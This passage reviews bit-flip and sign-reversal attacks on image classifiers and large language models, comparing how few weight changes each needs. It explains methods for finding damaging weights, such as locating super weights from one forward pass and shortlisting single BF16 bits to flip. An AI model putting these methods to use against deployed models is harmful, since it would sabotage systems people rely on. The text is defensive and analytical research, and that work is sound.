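Here μ and σ are the average and spread of the signals that the synthetic images produce in each batch-normalisation layer, and α and β set the balance between the two parts. The first part makes these signals resemble those from real images, and the second makes the network assign each image its chosen label. After about 500 adjustments, the images are ready for the bit search.

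With four flips, Ghavami and colleagues lowered the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 75.96% to 13.94%. After 30 flips, they compared synthetic images with real ones on two networks and two datasets:

| Network and dataset | Accuracy before | After 30 flips, synthetic images | After 30 flips, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 75.96% | 3.6% | 3.94% |
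| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 72.34% | 11.05% | 5.8% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.63% | 15.08% | 10.1% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.05% | 24.3% | 11.5% |

The attack worked as well with synthetic images as with real ones in the first case and somewhat less well in the other three. It badly damaged all four networks, so the lack of real data made the attack a little less precise but did not prevent it.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *ZeBRA*, create their images in nearly the same way, but they also discard a batch that leads to a weak attack and generate another. They compared this with the ordinary Bit-Flip Attack over 50 trials per network, all with 8-bit weights. The table gives the average number of flips needed to reach guessing, with the best and worst trials in brackets:

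| Network and dataset | Bit-Flip Attack, real images | ZeBRA, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 30.3 (8 to failure at 50) | 10.5 (8 to 11) |
| VGG11, ImageNet | 16.5 (9 to 35) | 8.5 (6 to 10) |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 8.1 (5 to 15) | 7.2 (6 to 9) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 8.4 (2 to 30) | 4.7 (4 to 6) |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 2.7 (1 to 8) | 1.7 (1 to 2) |

Averaged over the ImageNet networks, the best trial with real images needed 3.8 flips and the best with synthetic images needed 4.0, so these results do not show that synthetic images are better. ZeBRA does better on average, at least partly because it can try again, but an attacker with plenty of real images could also do that.

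The results show how much the Bit-Flip Attack depends on its batch. Park and colleagues used batches of 64 images, and on CIFAR-10, 26% of their trials with real images failed to reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing within 50 flips. Rakin and colleagues needed only 7 to 17 flips for ResNet-20, but they ran five trials and used batches of 128.

Park and colleagues also tried pure noise, with neither part of the objective applied, and the attack never succeeded within its limit of 40 flips. The search evidently needs information from the stored averages and the labels. Unlike some later methods, the Bit-Flip Attack cannot work from random input.

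ZeBRA's main results relied on some real data. The attack created its own images to choose which bits to flip, but Park and colleagues used real images to check when accuracy had fallen far enough. When they used synthetic images for this check too, the attack tended to stop early, leaving ResNet-18 with an average accuracy of 8.4% and ResNet-50 with 12.3%, well above the target of 0.2%. That is still severe damage, but an attacker without any real data would not know how much accuracy remained.

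MobileNetV2, a compact network for phones, sometimes collapsed after a single flip. Parts of the network process each channel of the signal separately and then mix all the channels. One altered weight can give a single channel very large values, which the mixing step passes to every output channel. Park and colleagues suggest that other networks with this design are similarly fragile.

ZeBRA has less information to use when a network does not store averages from training. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together, normally store none. In a later comparison by Galil and colleagues, ten flips chosen by ZeBRA removed 45.8% of the accuracy of one such network, ViT-B/16, while ten flips chosen with real images removed 90.9%. The missing averages may explain the difference.

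### Deep Neural Lesion

Deep Neural Lesion, an attack by Galil and colleagues, needs no data, and its basic form never runs the network. The attack reverses the signs of the weights that are largest in magnitude in the first ten layers, changing at most one in each kernel, or filter.

The restriction to early layers can matter more than the ranking. Galil and colleagues showed this with ShuffleNetV2, another compact network, by changing which layers the attack could choose from. The table gives the relative accuracy reduction in per cent:

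| Layers available | 1 reversal | 2 reversals | 5 reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| First 100 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| First 10 | 93.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| First 2 | 93.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| First 1 | 59.5 | 53.7 | 88.5 |
| Last 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

ShuffleNetV2's largest weights are in its later layers, where reversing them does almost nothing, so an attacker who ranked all the weights together would conclude that the network was robust. One reversal does the same damage whether the attack can use the first two layers or the first ten, but less if it can use only the first. The weight whose reversal removes 93.9% of the network's accuracy is therefore probably in the second layer.

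In most of the networks Galil and colleagues tested, the largest weights are already concentrated near the input, so restricting the ranking to the first few layers changes less. They found that any limit from one to ten layers worked better on average than ranking the whole network, and chose ten for simplicity.

Early layers detect simple features such as edges, and every later layer depends on them. Galil and colleagues also note that if each layer can enlarge an error by at most some factor, an error from an early layer can grow by at most the product of all the later factors. With three later layers and a factor of 2 each, this bound is eightfold. Real errors may grow much less or shrink, so Galil and colleagues treat the bound as motivation for their method rather than proof.

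The one-pass version of the attack ranks weights by the mixture of size and gradient described earlier, but keeps the limits on layers and kernels. The random image it runs on has little effect on the result. Across ten images on five networks, the standard deviation of the accuracy reduction was 0.02.

### Why two reversals in one kernel can cancel

A kernel multiplies each value in a small patch of its input by a weight and adds up the results. If w holds the weights and x the values in the patch, the output is y = w·x. Reversing the signs of weights i and j changes the output by

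Δy = −2(w_i x_i + w_j x_j)

Reversing the signs of two weights in the same kernel can change its output less than reversing one, because the two effects cancel when they have opposite signs. For example, a kernel that detects horizontal edges by subtracting the brightness below a line from the brightness above it might have a weight of 2 for a point above the line and −2 for a point below. On an even patch where both points have a brightness of 1, reversing only the first weight changes the output by −4. Reversing both changes it by −2 × (2 − 2) = 0.

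Real patches are not perfectly even, so the average over many patches is more informative. For inputs that average zero, the average squared change is

4(w_i² Σ_ii + w_j² Σ_jj + 2 w_i w_j Σ_ij)

Σ_ii and Σ_jj measure how much each input varies, and Σ_ij measures how much they vary together. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so Σ_ij is usually positive. If the weights have opposite signs, the last term is negative and reduces the total.

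In the example, if both inputs have a variance of 1 and Σ_ij is 0.8, reversing one weight gives an average squared change of 16 in the output. Reversing both gives 4 × (4 + 4 − 6.4), or 6.4, so the second reversal undoes more than half of the first one's effect. If the attacker reverses one such weight in each of two kernels, the average squared change is 16 in each kernel's output.

The limit of one reversal per kernel keeps an attacker from choosing bad combinations, but the same formula suggests that it also rules out some good ones. If both weights were 2, reversing them together would give 4 × (4 + 4 + 6.4), or 57.6, which is more than the 32 from two separate kernels.

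Galil and colleagues observed in MobileNetV3-Large that sign reversals within the same kernel can partly cancel each other. Reversing the signs of two weights removed 81.3% of the network's accuracy. Reversing a third in a kernel that the attack had already changed shrank the reduction to 47.0%, while reversing a third in a new kernel raised it to 94.0%.

Changes in different kernels can also offset each other. In RegNet-Y 16GF, six reversals removed 74.2% of the accuracy. Adding a seventh in the same kernel as an earlier one reduced this loss to 66.5%, while adding one in a different kernel reduced it slightly, to 73.2%. The effect of a set of changes depends on how they combine throughout the network, so the limit per kernel addresses only the most obvious offsetting.

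### Results on 48 classifiers

Galil and colleagues tested the attack on 48 ImageNet classifiers. They report that ten reversals removed more than 60% of the accuracy in 43 of them, but their full tables show 42, for both the basic attack and the one-pass version. The discrepancy may come from ResNet-50, because their results for the basic attack on it conflict. One table shows eight reversals removing 99.7% of its accuracy, while another shows ten removing only 51.9%.

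The headline result for ResNet-50, a 99.8% reduction from two reversals, comes from the one-pass version of the attack. A single reversal is enough for a 99.4% reduction. Two reversals with the basic attack give a reduction of only 6.6%, so the gradient identifies the most important weight in this network, while size alone does not.

The gradient does not always help. Averaged over attacks of one to ten reversals, the one-pass version did more damage than the basic attack on 21 of the 48 classifiers, the same on 15 and less on 12. Some of the differences were large:

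| Classifier | Basic attack, average reduction | One-pass version, average reduction |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.8% | 99.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 25.1% | 67.5% |
| VGG16 | 67.4% | 67.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.5% | 79.8% |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 73.6% | 36.1% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 49.5% | 7.5% |

An attacker who couldn't run the network on real images would have to guess which score suited it, instead of trying both.

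Some classifiers resisted both versions of the attack. Ten reversals by either version removed only 32.4% of ResNet-152's accuracy, but one reversal removed 99.7% of the accuracy of ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. Galil and colleagues compared networks of different sizes within five families and found no clear link between size and vulnerability. For example, ViT-B/16 is much larger than ViT-Tiny but still lost 97.2% of its accuracy after one reversal by the basic attack.

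The attack also worked on classifiers for textures, aircraft, food and cars. Across three types of network, five reversals chosen by size alone removed at least 85% of the accuracy in every case.

Many of the 48 classifiers tolerated up to 100,000 random reversals, about 0.4% of the weights in ResNet-50, so the weights Deep Neural Lesion chooses are far from typical. It is less clear how much of the attack's effect comes from its ranking of the weights. The random reversals fell anywhere in the network, while the attack used only the first ten layers, which often contain a small share of the weights. Random reversals within those ten layers would be a fairer control, and the ShuffleNetV2 results suggest that they might do much more damage than reversals spread across the whole network.

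Sign reversals were also often more damaging than flips of the top exponent bit, even though exponent flips can change a weight far more. With ten flips per network, sign reversals did more damage in six of 11 image networks, exponent flips did more in four, and one collapsed equally under both. In EfficientNet-B0, sign reversals removed 95.8% of the accuracy and exponent flips only 37.4%.

The ranking by size may explain this. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 2 or more shrinks it almost to zero, which should do about a quarter as much damage as reversing its sign. An attacker who chooses the largest weights is the most likely to pick such weights. For exponent flips, a weight just below 2 would be a better target than a weight of 5.

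### Detection and segmentation

Image networks can also locate objects in a photograph and trace their outlines, tasks known as detection and segmentation. Such a network usually has a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and separate parts that use those features to draw boxes and outlines. Galil and colleagues attacked only the backbone and tested the networks on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both how many objects a network finds and how accurately it places them:

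| Network | Task | Before | 1 reversal | 2 reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | boxes | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | outlines | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-101 backbone | boxes | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-101 backbone | outlines | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| YOLOv8-seg | boxes | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| YOLOv8-seg | outlines | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

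The first five rows show real collapses. The last says little, because YOLOv8-seg scored only 0.05 for outlines before the attack.

The damaged networks failed in different ways. In one photograph of a dog, Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone outlined the animal accurately but gave it the wrong label. YOLOv8-seg missed the dog and wrongly detected a bird on its tail. Galil and colleagues attribute Mask R-CNN's accurate outline to the parts after the backbone, which the attack had left intact.

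One basic reversal almost destroyed Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, but one reduced the ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy by only 6.7%. The backbone and the classifier share the same general design but were trained differently. A network's architecture is therefore a poor guide to how fragile a particular trained copy will be.

### Gradients collected during training

An attacker who can observe training can score the weights without any extra passes through the network. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, use the gradients that training computes anyway. They score each weight by

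S = Σ (α|θ| + βg²)

The sum runs over samples taken during the last three passes through the training data. As in the one-pass attack, the squared gradient g² stands in for curvature, while α and β set the balance between size and curvature. Gradients are small by this stage and their squares are smaller still, so the score will rank weights almost entirely by size unless β is far larger than α.

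Adding a weight's size to its curvature also differs from the quadratic estimate, which multiplies the curvature by the square of the weight. The sum can be high for a large weight that has no effect on the loss, whereas the product would be zero.

Rahaman and colleagues reversed the signs of the 25 highest-scoring weights in floating-point networks, and did the same with their own run of Galil and colleagues' one-pass attack. Accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over three runs, was:

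| Network | Before | (A)iSpy score | One-pass attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.2% | 5.9% | 58.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.0% | 0.5% | 50.3% |
| VGG16 | 85.1% | 17.8% | 84.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.1% | 20.9% | 76.4% |

Attacks using the scores from training did more damage in every case, including six further tests on smaller photographs. Rahaman and colleagues argue that gathering gradients from more than a hundred batches filters out the noise in a single pass. This is plausible, since accuracy after the one-pass attacks on ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 22.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for their method.

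However, the one-pass attack did much less damage in Rahaman and colleagues' comparison, where 25 reversals removed about 43% of ResNet-50's accuracy, than in Galil and colleagues' experiments, where a single reversal removed 99.4%. The networks differed, because Rahaman and colleagues trained theirs further before the attack, and their ResNet-50 started at 89.0% accuracy instead of 80.4%. The choice of layers could also matter, given its effect on ShuffleNetV2. The size of (A)iSpy's advantage is uncertain until someone runs both methods on the same networks with the same limits. The comparison also leaves out random reversals, so it doesn't measure how much better the score works than chance.

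### Comparing the flip counts

Most of these attacks have results for ResNet-50, which allows a rough comparison. The figures are for ImageNet except where the table gives another dataset:

| Attack | Data used to choose flips | Number format | Flips | Accuracy reduction | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-Flip Attack, original test | real images | 8-bit | 11 | over 99.7% | median of 5 runs |
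| Bit-Flip Attack, ZeBRA comparison | real images | 8-bit | 8.4 | 99.8% | mean of 50 runs |
| DeepHammer | real images | 8-bit | 23 | down to guessing | best of 5 runs |
| BDFA, on CIFAR-100 | synthetic images | 8-bit | 4 | 81.6% | 5 runs |
| ZeBRA | synthetic images | 8-bit | 4.7 | 99.8% | mean of 50 runs |
| Deep Neural Lesion, basic | none | floating-point | 10 | 51.9% | single result |
| Deep Neural Lesion, one-pass | one random image | floating-point | 1 | 99.4% | single result |
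| (A)iSpy | gradients from training | floating-point | 25 | 99.4% | mean of 3 runs |

The counts do not all measure the same thing. The Bit-Flip Attack and ZeBRA flipped bits until accuracy fell to a target, so their counts are the number of flips needed. Rahaman and colleagues always made 25 reversals, though fewer might have been enough. Only DeepHammer's count, 23 flips, accounts for the limits of real memory chips.

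The number format matters too. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes a small weight more than reversing its sign would, but can change a large weight less. Galil and colleagues report their comparison of attacks twice, with matching ResNet-50 figures, but describe the networks as 8-bit in one place and full-precision in the other. The comparison therefore does not show whether Deep Neural Lesion needs fewer flips than ZeBRA in the same format.

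## How few changes break a large language model?

Changing a single weight is enough to stop some large language models from producing usable text. An attacker can find such a weight by looking for unusually large signals inside the network, or by testing a short list of high-scoring candidates. Changing the largest weights is often harmless. The same change can multiply one measure of error by thousands while leaving a multiple-choice score mostly intact.

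### Super weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The model represents each token as a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. Both parts add their results to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a very large number from an early block can persist through all the later ones.

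The feed-forward part expands the hidden state into a longer list and then shrinks it back with a table of weights called the down-projection. Output i of the down-projection is

y_i = Σ w_ij x_j

where x_j is input j and w_ij is the weight that connects them. If one input is very large and its weight is large too, their product dominates the sum, and the output spikes. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced persistent spikes in several models to individual weights of this kind, which they call super weights. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) gives the position of the one in Llama 2 7B, at row 2,533 and column 7,890 of an early down-projection. That weight multiplies one of 11,008 inputs and adds the result to one of the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state.

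When Yu and colleagues set a single super weight to zero, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by three orders of magnitude, and its accuracy fell to chance. In an example from Apple's article *The “Super Weight”*, Llama-7B completes a sentence sensibly with the weight in place but writes gibberish without it. According to Graphcore Research's summary of the paper, also titled *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, the activation spikes appear whatever the prompt, and super weights lower the probability of very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the full stop.

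A number that is always large might seem to carry no information. Qiu, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, argues that such numbers set the scale for all the others. Before each part of a block, a normalisation step divides the hidden state by its root mean square. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, all of size 1 except for one spike of 1,000. The root mean square is then

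√((4,095 + 1,000²) / 4,096) ≈ 15.7

so normalisation shrinks the ordinary numbers to about 0.064. Without the spike they stay at 1, nearly sixteen times as large as the next layer learned to expect. The same thing happens in every later block that relied on the spike, which would explain how one weight can disrupt a whole model.

An attacker can locate a super weight by running the model once on any prompt. If a down-projection's input spikes at index j and its output spikes at index i, the super weight is in row i, column j. The attacker must choose how large a value counts as a spike. *Float8@2bits* (2026), which uses this method to find layers to compress less aggressively, sets the threshold by hand at 50 for the Llama models and 200 for the Qwen3 models.

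### Perplexity and multiple-choice scores

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text. If the model gives the correct token at position i a probability of p_i, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i)

The quantity inside the brackets is the average loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a perplexity of 50,000. Perplexity has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. If the computer rounds even one such probability to zero, the perplexity is infinite.

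Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal experiment on five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had found. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles and accuracy on two multiple-choice tests:

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Science questions, four choices | Sentence completion, two choices |
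|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% | 61.6% → 49.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% | 67.5% → 62.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% | 73.5% → 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% | 75.3% → 49.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% | 73.9% → 48.2% |

OLMo-1B's perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663, and its accuracy on the science questions fell almost to 25%, the level expected from guessing. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more, by a factor of about 4,400, but its accuracy on the same questions fell by only 12.8 points. OLMo-1B lost 94% of its accuracy above the guessing level, compared with about a quarter for OLMo-7B.

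Part of the contrast comes from the exponential in the formula. OLMo-7B's average loss, which importance scores are meant to predict, rose from 2.26 to 10.65, a severe increase but less than fivefold.

The rest comes from how the multiple-choice test is scored. The program picks whichever of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability, so only their order matters. Suppose the natural logarithms of the four probabilities are −2, −5, −6 and −7, with the correct answer first. After the damage they are −12, −13, −13.5 and −14. The correct answer is now 22,000 times less probable, but it still ranks first and earns full marks. A model in that state would be useless for writing text, since it would almost never produce the correct answer unprompted.

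Subramanian and colleagues attribute OLMo-7B's milder drop in accuracy to its larger capacity. Their table is evidence against this explanation, because Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are about as large and the accuracy of both fell to the level of random guessing.

Yu and colleagues had located the spikes from a single run, so Subramanian and colleagues also checked whether the spikes depend on the input. They ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and recorded which weight positions produced the largest spikes in each. Only 58 positions were recorded across all the passages. Nine of them appeared in every passage, and the next most frequent appeared in only 63%. An attacker therefore needs very little text to find the main spikes in this model. However, the removal experiment zeroed two published positions and did not test the nine one by one, so some of the nine may produce large spikes without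 being critical.

### Large weights that do nothing

Subramanian and colleagues then tested five more models: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and three Llama models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This time they zeroed the two largest weights in the down-projections instead of looking for spikes. Perplexity changed by less than 0.2% in every case, and no accuracy score moved by more than half a point. The largest weights in the Qwen model were about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, so small weights do not explain its result.

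The down-projection multiplies each weight by its input, which a ranking by weight size ignores. A weight of 0.8 with an input of 500 adds 400 to its output, while a weight of 1.2 with an input of 0.1 adds only 0.12, so zeroing the larger weight barely changes the output. The curvature of the loss along a weight also tends to grow with the square of its input, so a score that includes curvature could distinguish these two weights.

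Subramanian and colleagues conclude that some language models have no super weights, but their experiment does not establish this because it changed both the models and the selection method at once. The five models may have no super weights, or ranking by size may have missed them. The second explanation looks more likely for at least one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Float8@2bits* applies its spike threshold to this model, and a later attack, described below, ruined it with one flipped bit. Zeroing the weights behind the spikes in all five models would test this directly.

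Changing a sensitive weight slightly, without setting it to zero, can also damage a model. In another experiment, Subramanian and colleagues trained the OLMo models on science questions but allowed only the highest-ranked weights to change. Training 100 weights reduced OLMo-1B's accuracy from 60.7% to 25.3% and OLMo-7B's from 73.3% to 26.3%, although training is meant to raise accuracy. The trained weights changed by only about 8% on average.

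When Subramanian and colleagues trained 4,096 of the highest-ranked weights in OLMo-1B, accuracy fell to 26.3%. As a control, they trained 4,096 random weights from the down-projections, and accuracy rose to 64.2%. They ran the control only once, but the gap is far too large for ordinary variation between runs to explain.

### Masking weights by weight times gradient

Datta and colleagues tested whether their Weight-Adjusted Gradients, which multiply each weight by its gradient, find sensitive weights that size or gradient alone would miss. They trained three models on coding, mathematics or everyday reasoning, then scored every weight in the attention and feed-forward parts. They set the top-ranked weights to zero and had the models write out their answers.

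Masking about 1,500 weights, or 0.5 per million, brought LLaMA3.2-3B's scores close to zero on most of the tests. The other two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B, also collapsed or began to collapse with no more than two weights per million masked, which is about 8,000 weights in Qwen3-4B. Masking the same number of weights chosen by size or by gradient did much less damage and did not consistently cause collapse.

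In one sample problem given to Qwen3-4B, Greg and his three younger siblings split $20 equally, and the model has to work out each child's share. Masking 8,000 weights chosen by either of two versions of the score made the model repeat a single token. With a third version, the model stayed fluent but divided the money by three instead of four, leaving Greg out of the count. When the same number of weights were chosen by size or gradient, the model still gave the correct answer of $5. On a coding problem, masking 4,000 high-scoring weights made the model repeat the description of a function without ever writing the function.

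These scores can fall to zero because the model has to write an answer that matches the correct one. Even on HellaSwag, a reasoning test that usually offers four choices, a model that produces only repeated tokens scores 0% instead of the 25% expected from guessing. The drop would probably look smaller if the scoring only compared the probabilities of the four choices, as in the OLMo experiments.

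Datta and colleagues did not test masking random weights, but their comparisons with size and gradient partly make up for this. Zeroing the 1,500 largest weights did not ruin LLaMA3.2-3B, so zeroing just any 1,500 weights is not enough. The comparisons are therefore good evidence that the product of the two contains information that neither has alone.

Ranking weights by the product is still not an efficient way to find the fewest changes that break a model. Datta and colleagues had to mask about 1,500 weights to break LLaMA3.2-3B, while one to six super weights were enough in the models that Subramanian and colleagues broke. Super weights are typically in early down-projections, but most of the weights that Datta and colleagues masked were in the last layers. Either their score ranks the most critical single weights too low, or the three models they tested have no such weights.

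### Sign reversals in reasoning models

Galil and colleagues also tried Deep Neural Lesion, their attack that reverses the signs of large weights, on three language models that reason step by step before answering. They used 50 competition mathematics problems, on which Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 78%, Qwen3-4B 86% and Nemotron Nano 8B 94%. The basic version of the attack ranks weights by size alone, and the one-pass version adds gradients from one run on random tokens. The table gives the number of reversals and the relative accuracy reduction:

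| Model | Blocks available to the attack | Basic version | One-pass version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | first 5 | 2 → 100% | 1 → 71.8%; 4 → 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | all | 7 → 100% | under 90% after 100 |
| Qwen3-4B | first 5 | 30 → 2.3% | 28 → 95.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | all | 14 → 100% | 4 → 95.3% |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | first 5 | 32 → 100% | 17 → 100% |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | all | 87 → 93.2% | under 90% after 100 |

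After two reversals, Qwen3-30B-A3B did not make mathematical mistakes but repeated "I'm going to help you with the solution" over and over.

The best settings differed between models. Restricting the attack to early blocks made it much stronger on Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron Nano, but under the same restriction, 30 reversals with the basic version had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B. An attacker who could not run the model could not tell which restriction to use. The low counts in the table are the best results from several settings, so they understate how many reversals such an attacker would typically need.

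The random controls are fairer here than in the image experiments because the random reversals fell in the same five blocks as the attack. Qwen3-30B-A3B still scored 70% after 27 random reversals. Qwen3-4B scored 80% after 100, and Nemotron Nano 92%. The choice of weights clearly accounts for the collapse. Each of the 50 problems is worth two points, so the drops after random reversals amount to one to four problems and may be partly noise.

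Ranking weights by size works in these models, but it did not work in the five that Subramanian and colleagues tested. Galil and colleagues tested different models, allowed many more changes, and reversed the signs of weights instead of zeroing them, which changes each weight twice as much. Nemotron Nano is a version of Llama 3.1 8B, where zeroing the two largest down-projection weights had no effect. Breaking Nemotron Nano took 32 sign reversals in the early blocks, which suggests that size is a weak guide in that family and works only when the attacker can change more weights.

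### Damage that spreads from one expert

The result for Qwen3-30B-A3B is more surprising because the model is a mixture of experts. Each block has many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. The two reversed weights were in the down-projections of experts in different blocks, and many tokens never pass through either expert.

Galil and colleagues examined how the damage spreads in a related case, where they flipped the top exponent bit of a weight in one of the same experts. The model used that expert for only 4.14% of tokens, but its answer was gibberish from the first word. The first few words of the answer did not pass through the damaged expert, but some tokens of the question did. Attention probably carried those tokens' corrupted hidden states into everything the model wrote afterwards.

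This fits with *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, which reports that very few experts are pivotal to these models. Dividing a model into experts therefore does not confine the damage to the tokens that use the changed weight.

### Exponent flips

Importance scores matter much less when the attack flips exponent bits. One chosen flip of the top exponent bit in the first five blocks reduced the accuracy of all three reasoning models to 0%, but a random flip was enough to reduce Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy to 6%.

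The 6% figure comes from one reported flip. Results varied across Ko and colleagues' trials, so another random flip might have a far smaller effect.

Some exponent flips also turn a weight into infinity or NaN ("not a number"). If a weight's magnitude is between 1 and 2, flipping its top exponent bit sets every exponent bit to one, a pattern that floating-point formats reserve for these values. The expert described above ended up with one such value. These values are very destructive, but a program that scans the weights can find them easily.

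### Models that classify text

Galil and colleagues also reversed signs in BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, older and smaller language models that classify text instead of writing it. In each of nine combinations of model and task, attacks of up to ten reversals reduced accuracy by an average of between 70% and 83% in relative terms.

Those figures are hard to interpret. All the tasks have two possible labels, so guessing should score about 50%. BERT started at 93.2% at judging whether film reviews are positive, and an average reduction of 82.4% would leave it at about 16%. A classifier that scores 16% on a balanced two-label test is usually choosing the wrong label, which is odd for a network that has simply broken down. The scoring may have counted invalid outputs as errors. The attack evidently disrupts these models, but the size of the reduction may reflect the scoring as much as the damage.

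### One flipped bit

In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) looked for single bits that could ruin a language model if flipped, without producing an abnormal weight. Their attack considers only flips that keep the weight between the smallest and largest values already in its layer. It scores each weight by multiplying the size of its gradient by the largest change such a flip can make to it.

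The attack uses the score only to shortlist the 100 highest-scoring candidates. It flips each one in turn, measures accuracy on 100 test questions, and keeps the flip that lowers accuracy the most. Because the score rules out most weights with little computation, the search took about 18 minutes on one processor for a model with 14 billion weights, and most of that time was spent testing the candidates.

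Guo and colleagues attacked seven models in the BF16 format. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four choices per question, and how many single flips could each push accuracy below 25% on their own:

| Model | Accuracy before | After one flip | Single flips that push accuracy below guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% | 0% | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% | 0% | 15 |
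| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 0% | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 0% | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68% | 0% | 52 |
| Gemma3-12B | 72% | 0% | 22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 0% | 40 |

The figures are the best of three runs, so a single attempt might do worse. One flip can change a weight much less in the 8-bit format, but a single flip was still enough to break the model in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test. Gemma3-12B needed the most flips, five on one test and seven on the other.

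An accuracy of 0% on a four-choice test again reflects the scoring, which required the model to write the exact answer. Guo and colleagues tested flips found with MMLU on other tests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 23% to 0% on written mathematics problems, but only from 79% to 32% on the kind of science questions Subramanian and colleagues used. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 0% on the mathematics problems and from 83% to 41% on the science questions. The model evidently keeps some knowledge after the flip, even though it can no longer write a correct answer.

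Guo and colleagues don't report random in-range flips, so the experiment does not measure how much the score contributes. An earlier attack that they cite provides a weak control. It used gradients to choose sign bits in Qwen-1.8B, and the model still scored 94% on film reviews after 500 flips, whereas SBFA reduced the score to 0% with one flip. Flips within the normal range are therefore not destructive in general. The control is weak because the earlier attack flipped only sign bits and chose them differently.

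In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many of the critical bits were in the down-projection of the second block, the kind of layer where super weights occur. When Guo and colleagues excluded that weight matrix from the search, they still found 18 single-bit flips that each pushed accuracy below random guessing. Most were in the down-projection of the first block.

The location suggests that such a flip might work by creating a new spike in the hidden state. The flip can make a tiny weight nearly as large as the largest weight in its layer, but no larger, and the spike appears if that weight multiplies one of the very large inputs. Later layers would not have been trained to handle this new spike, whereas removing a super weight deletes a spike they rely on. SBFA's experiments do not test this explanation.

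### Does a larger model resist better?

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, argue that larger models are harder to damage. They score a bit by its sensitivity entropy, the average KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the bit flipped. Fisher information approximates the same divergence for small changes to a weight. Measuring the divergence after flipping the bit avoids this approximation but requires running the model again for each bit, so Yan and colleagues estimate it from a sample of inputs and then narrow the candidates with gradients.

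Yan and colleagues tested compressed versions of DeepSeek and Qwen models. Accuracy averaged 0.052 when they flipped one group of chosen bits and 0.573 when they flipped random bits. It is unclear how many flips produced these averages, because they describe the result as the effect of single bits but their set-up also mentions "500-bit flip units". The difference between chosen and random bits supports the importance score, but it is not solid evidence that one bit was enough.

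The comparison of sizes used 50 to 10,000 flips in models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. After 5,000 flips, accuracy was 0.048 in the smallest model and 0.584 in the largest. In a model with 7 billion weights, accuracy fell from 0.407 after 500 flips to 0.153 after 5,000.

Part of this difference arises because the largest model has 47 times as many weights as the smallest, so 5,000 flips affect a far smaller share of its weights. A fairer comparison for scattered damage would flip the same proportion of bits in each model.

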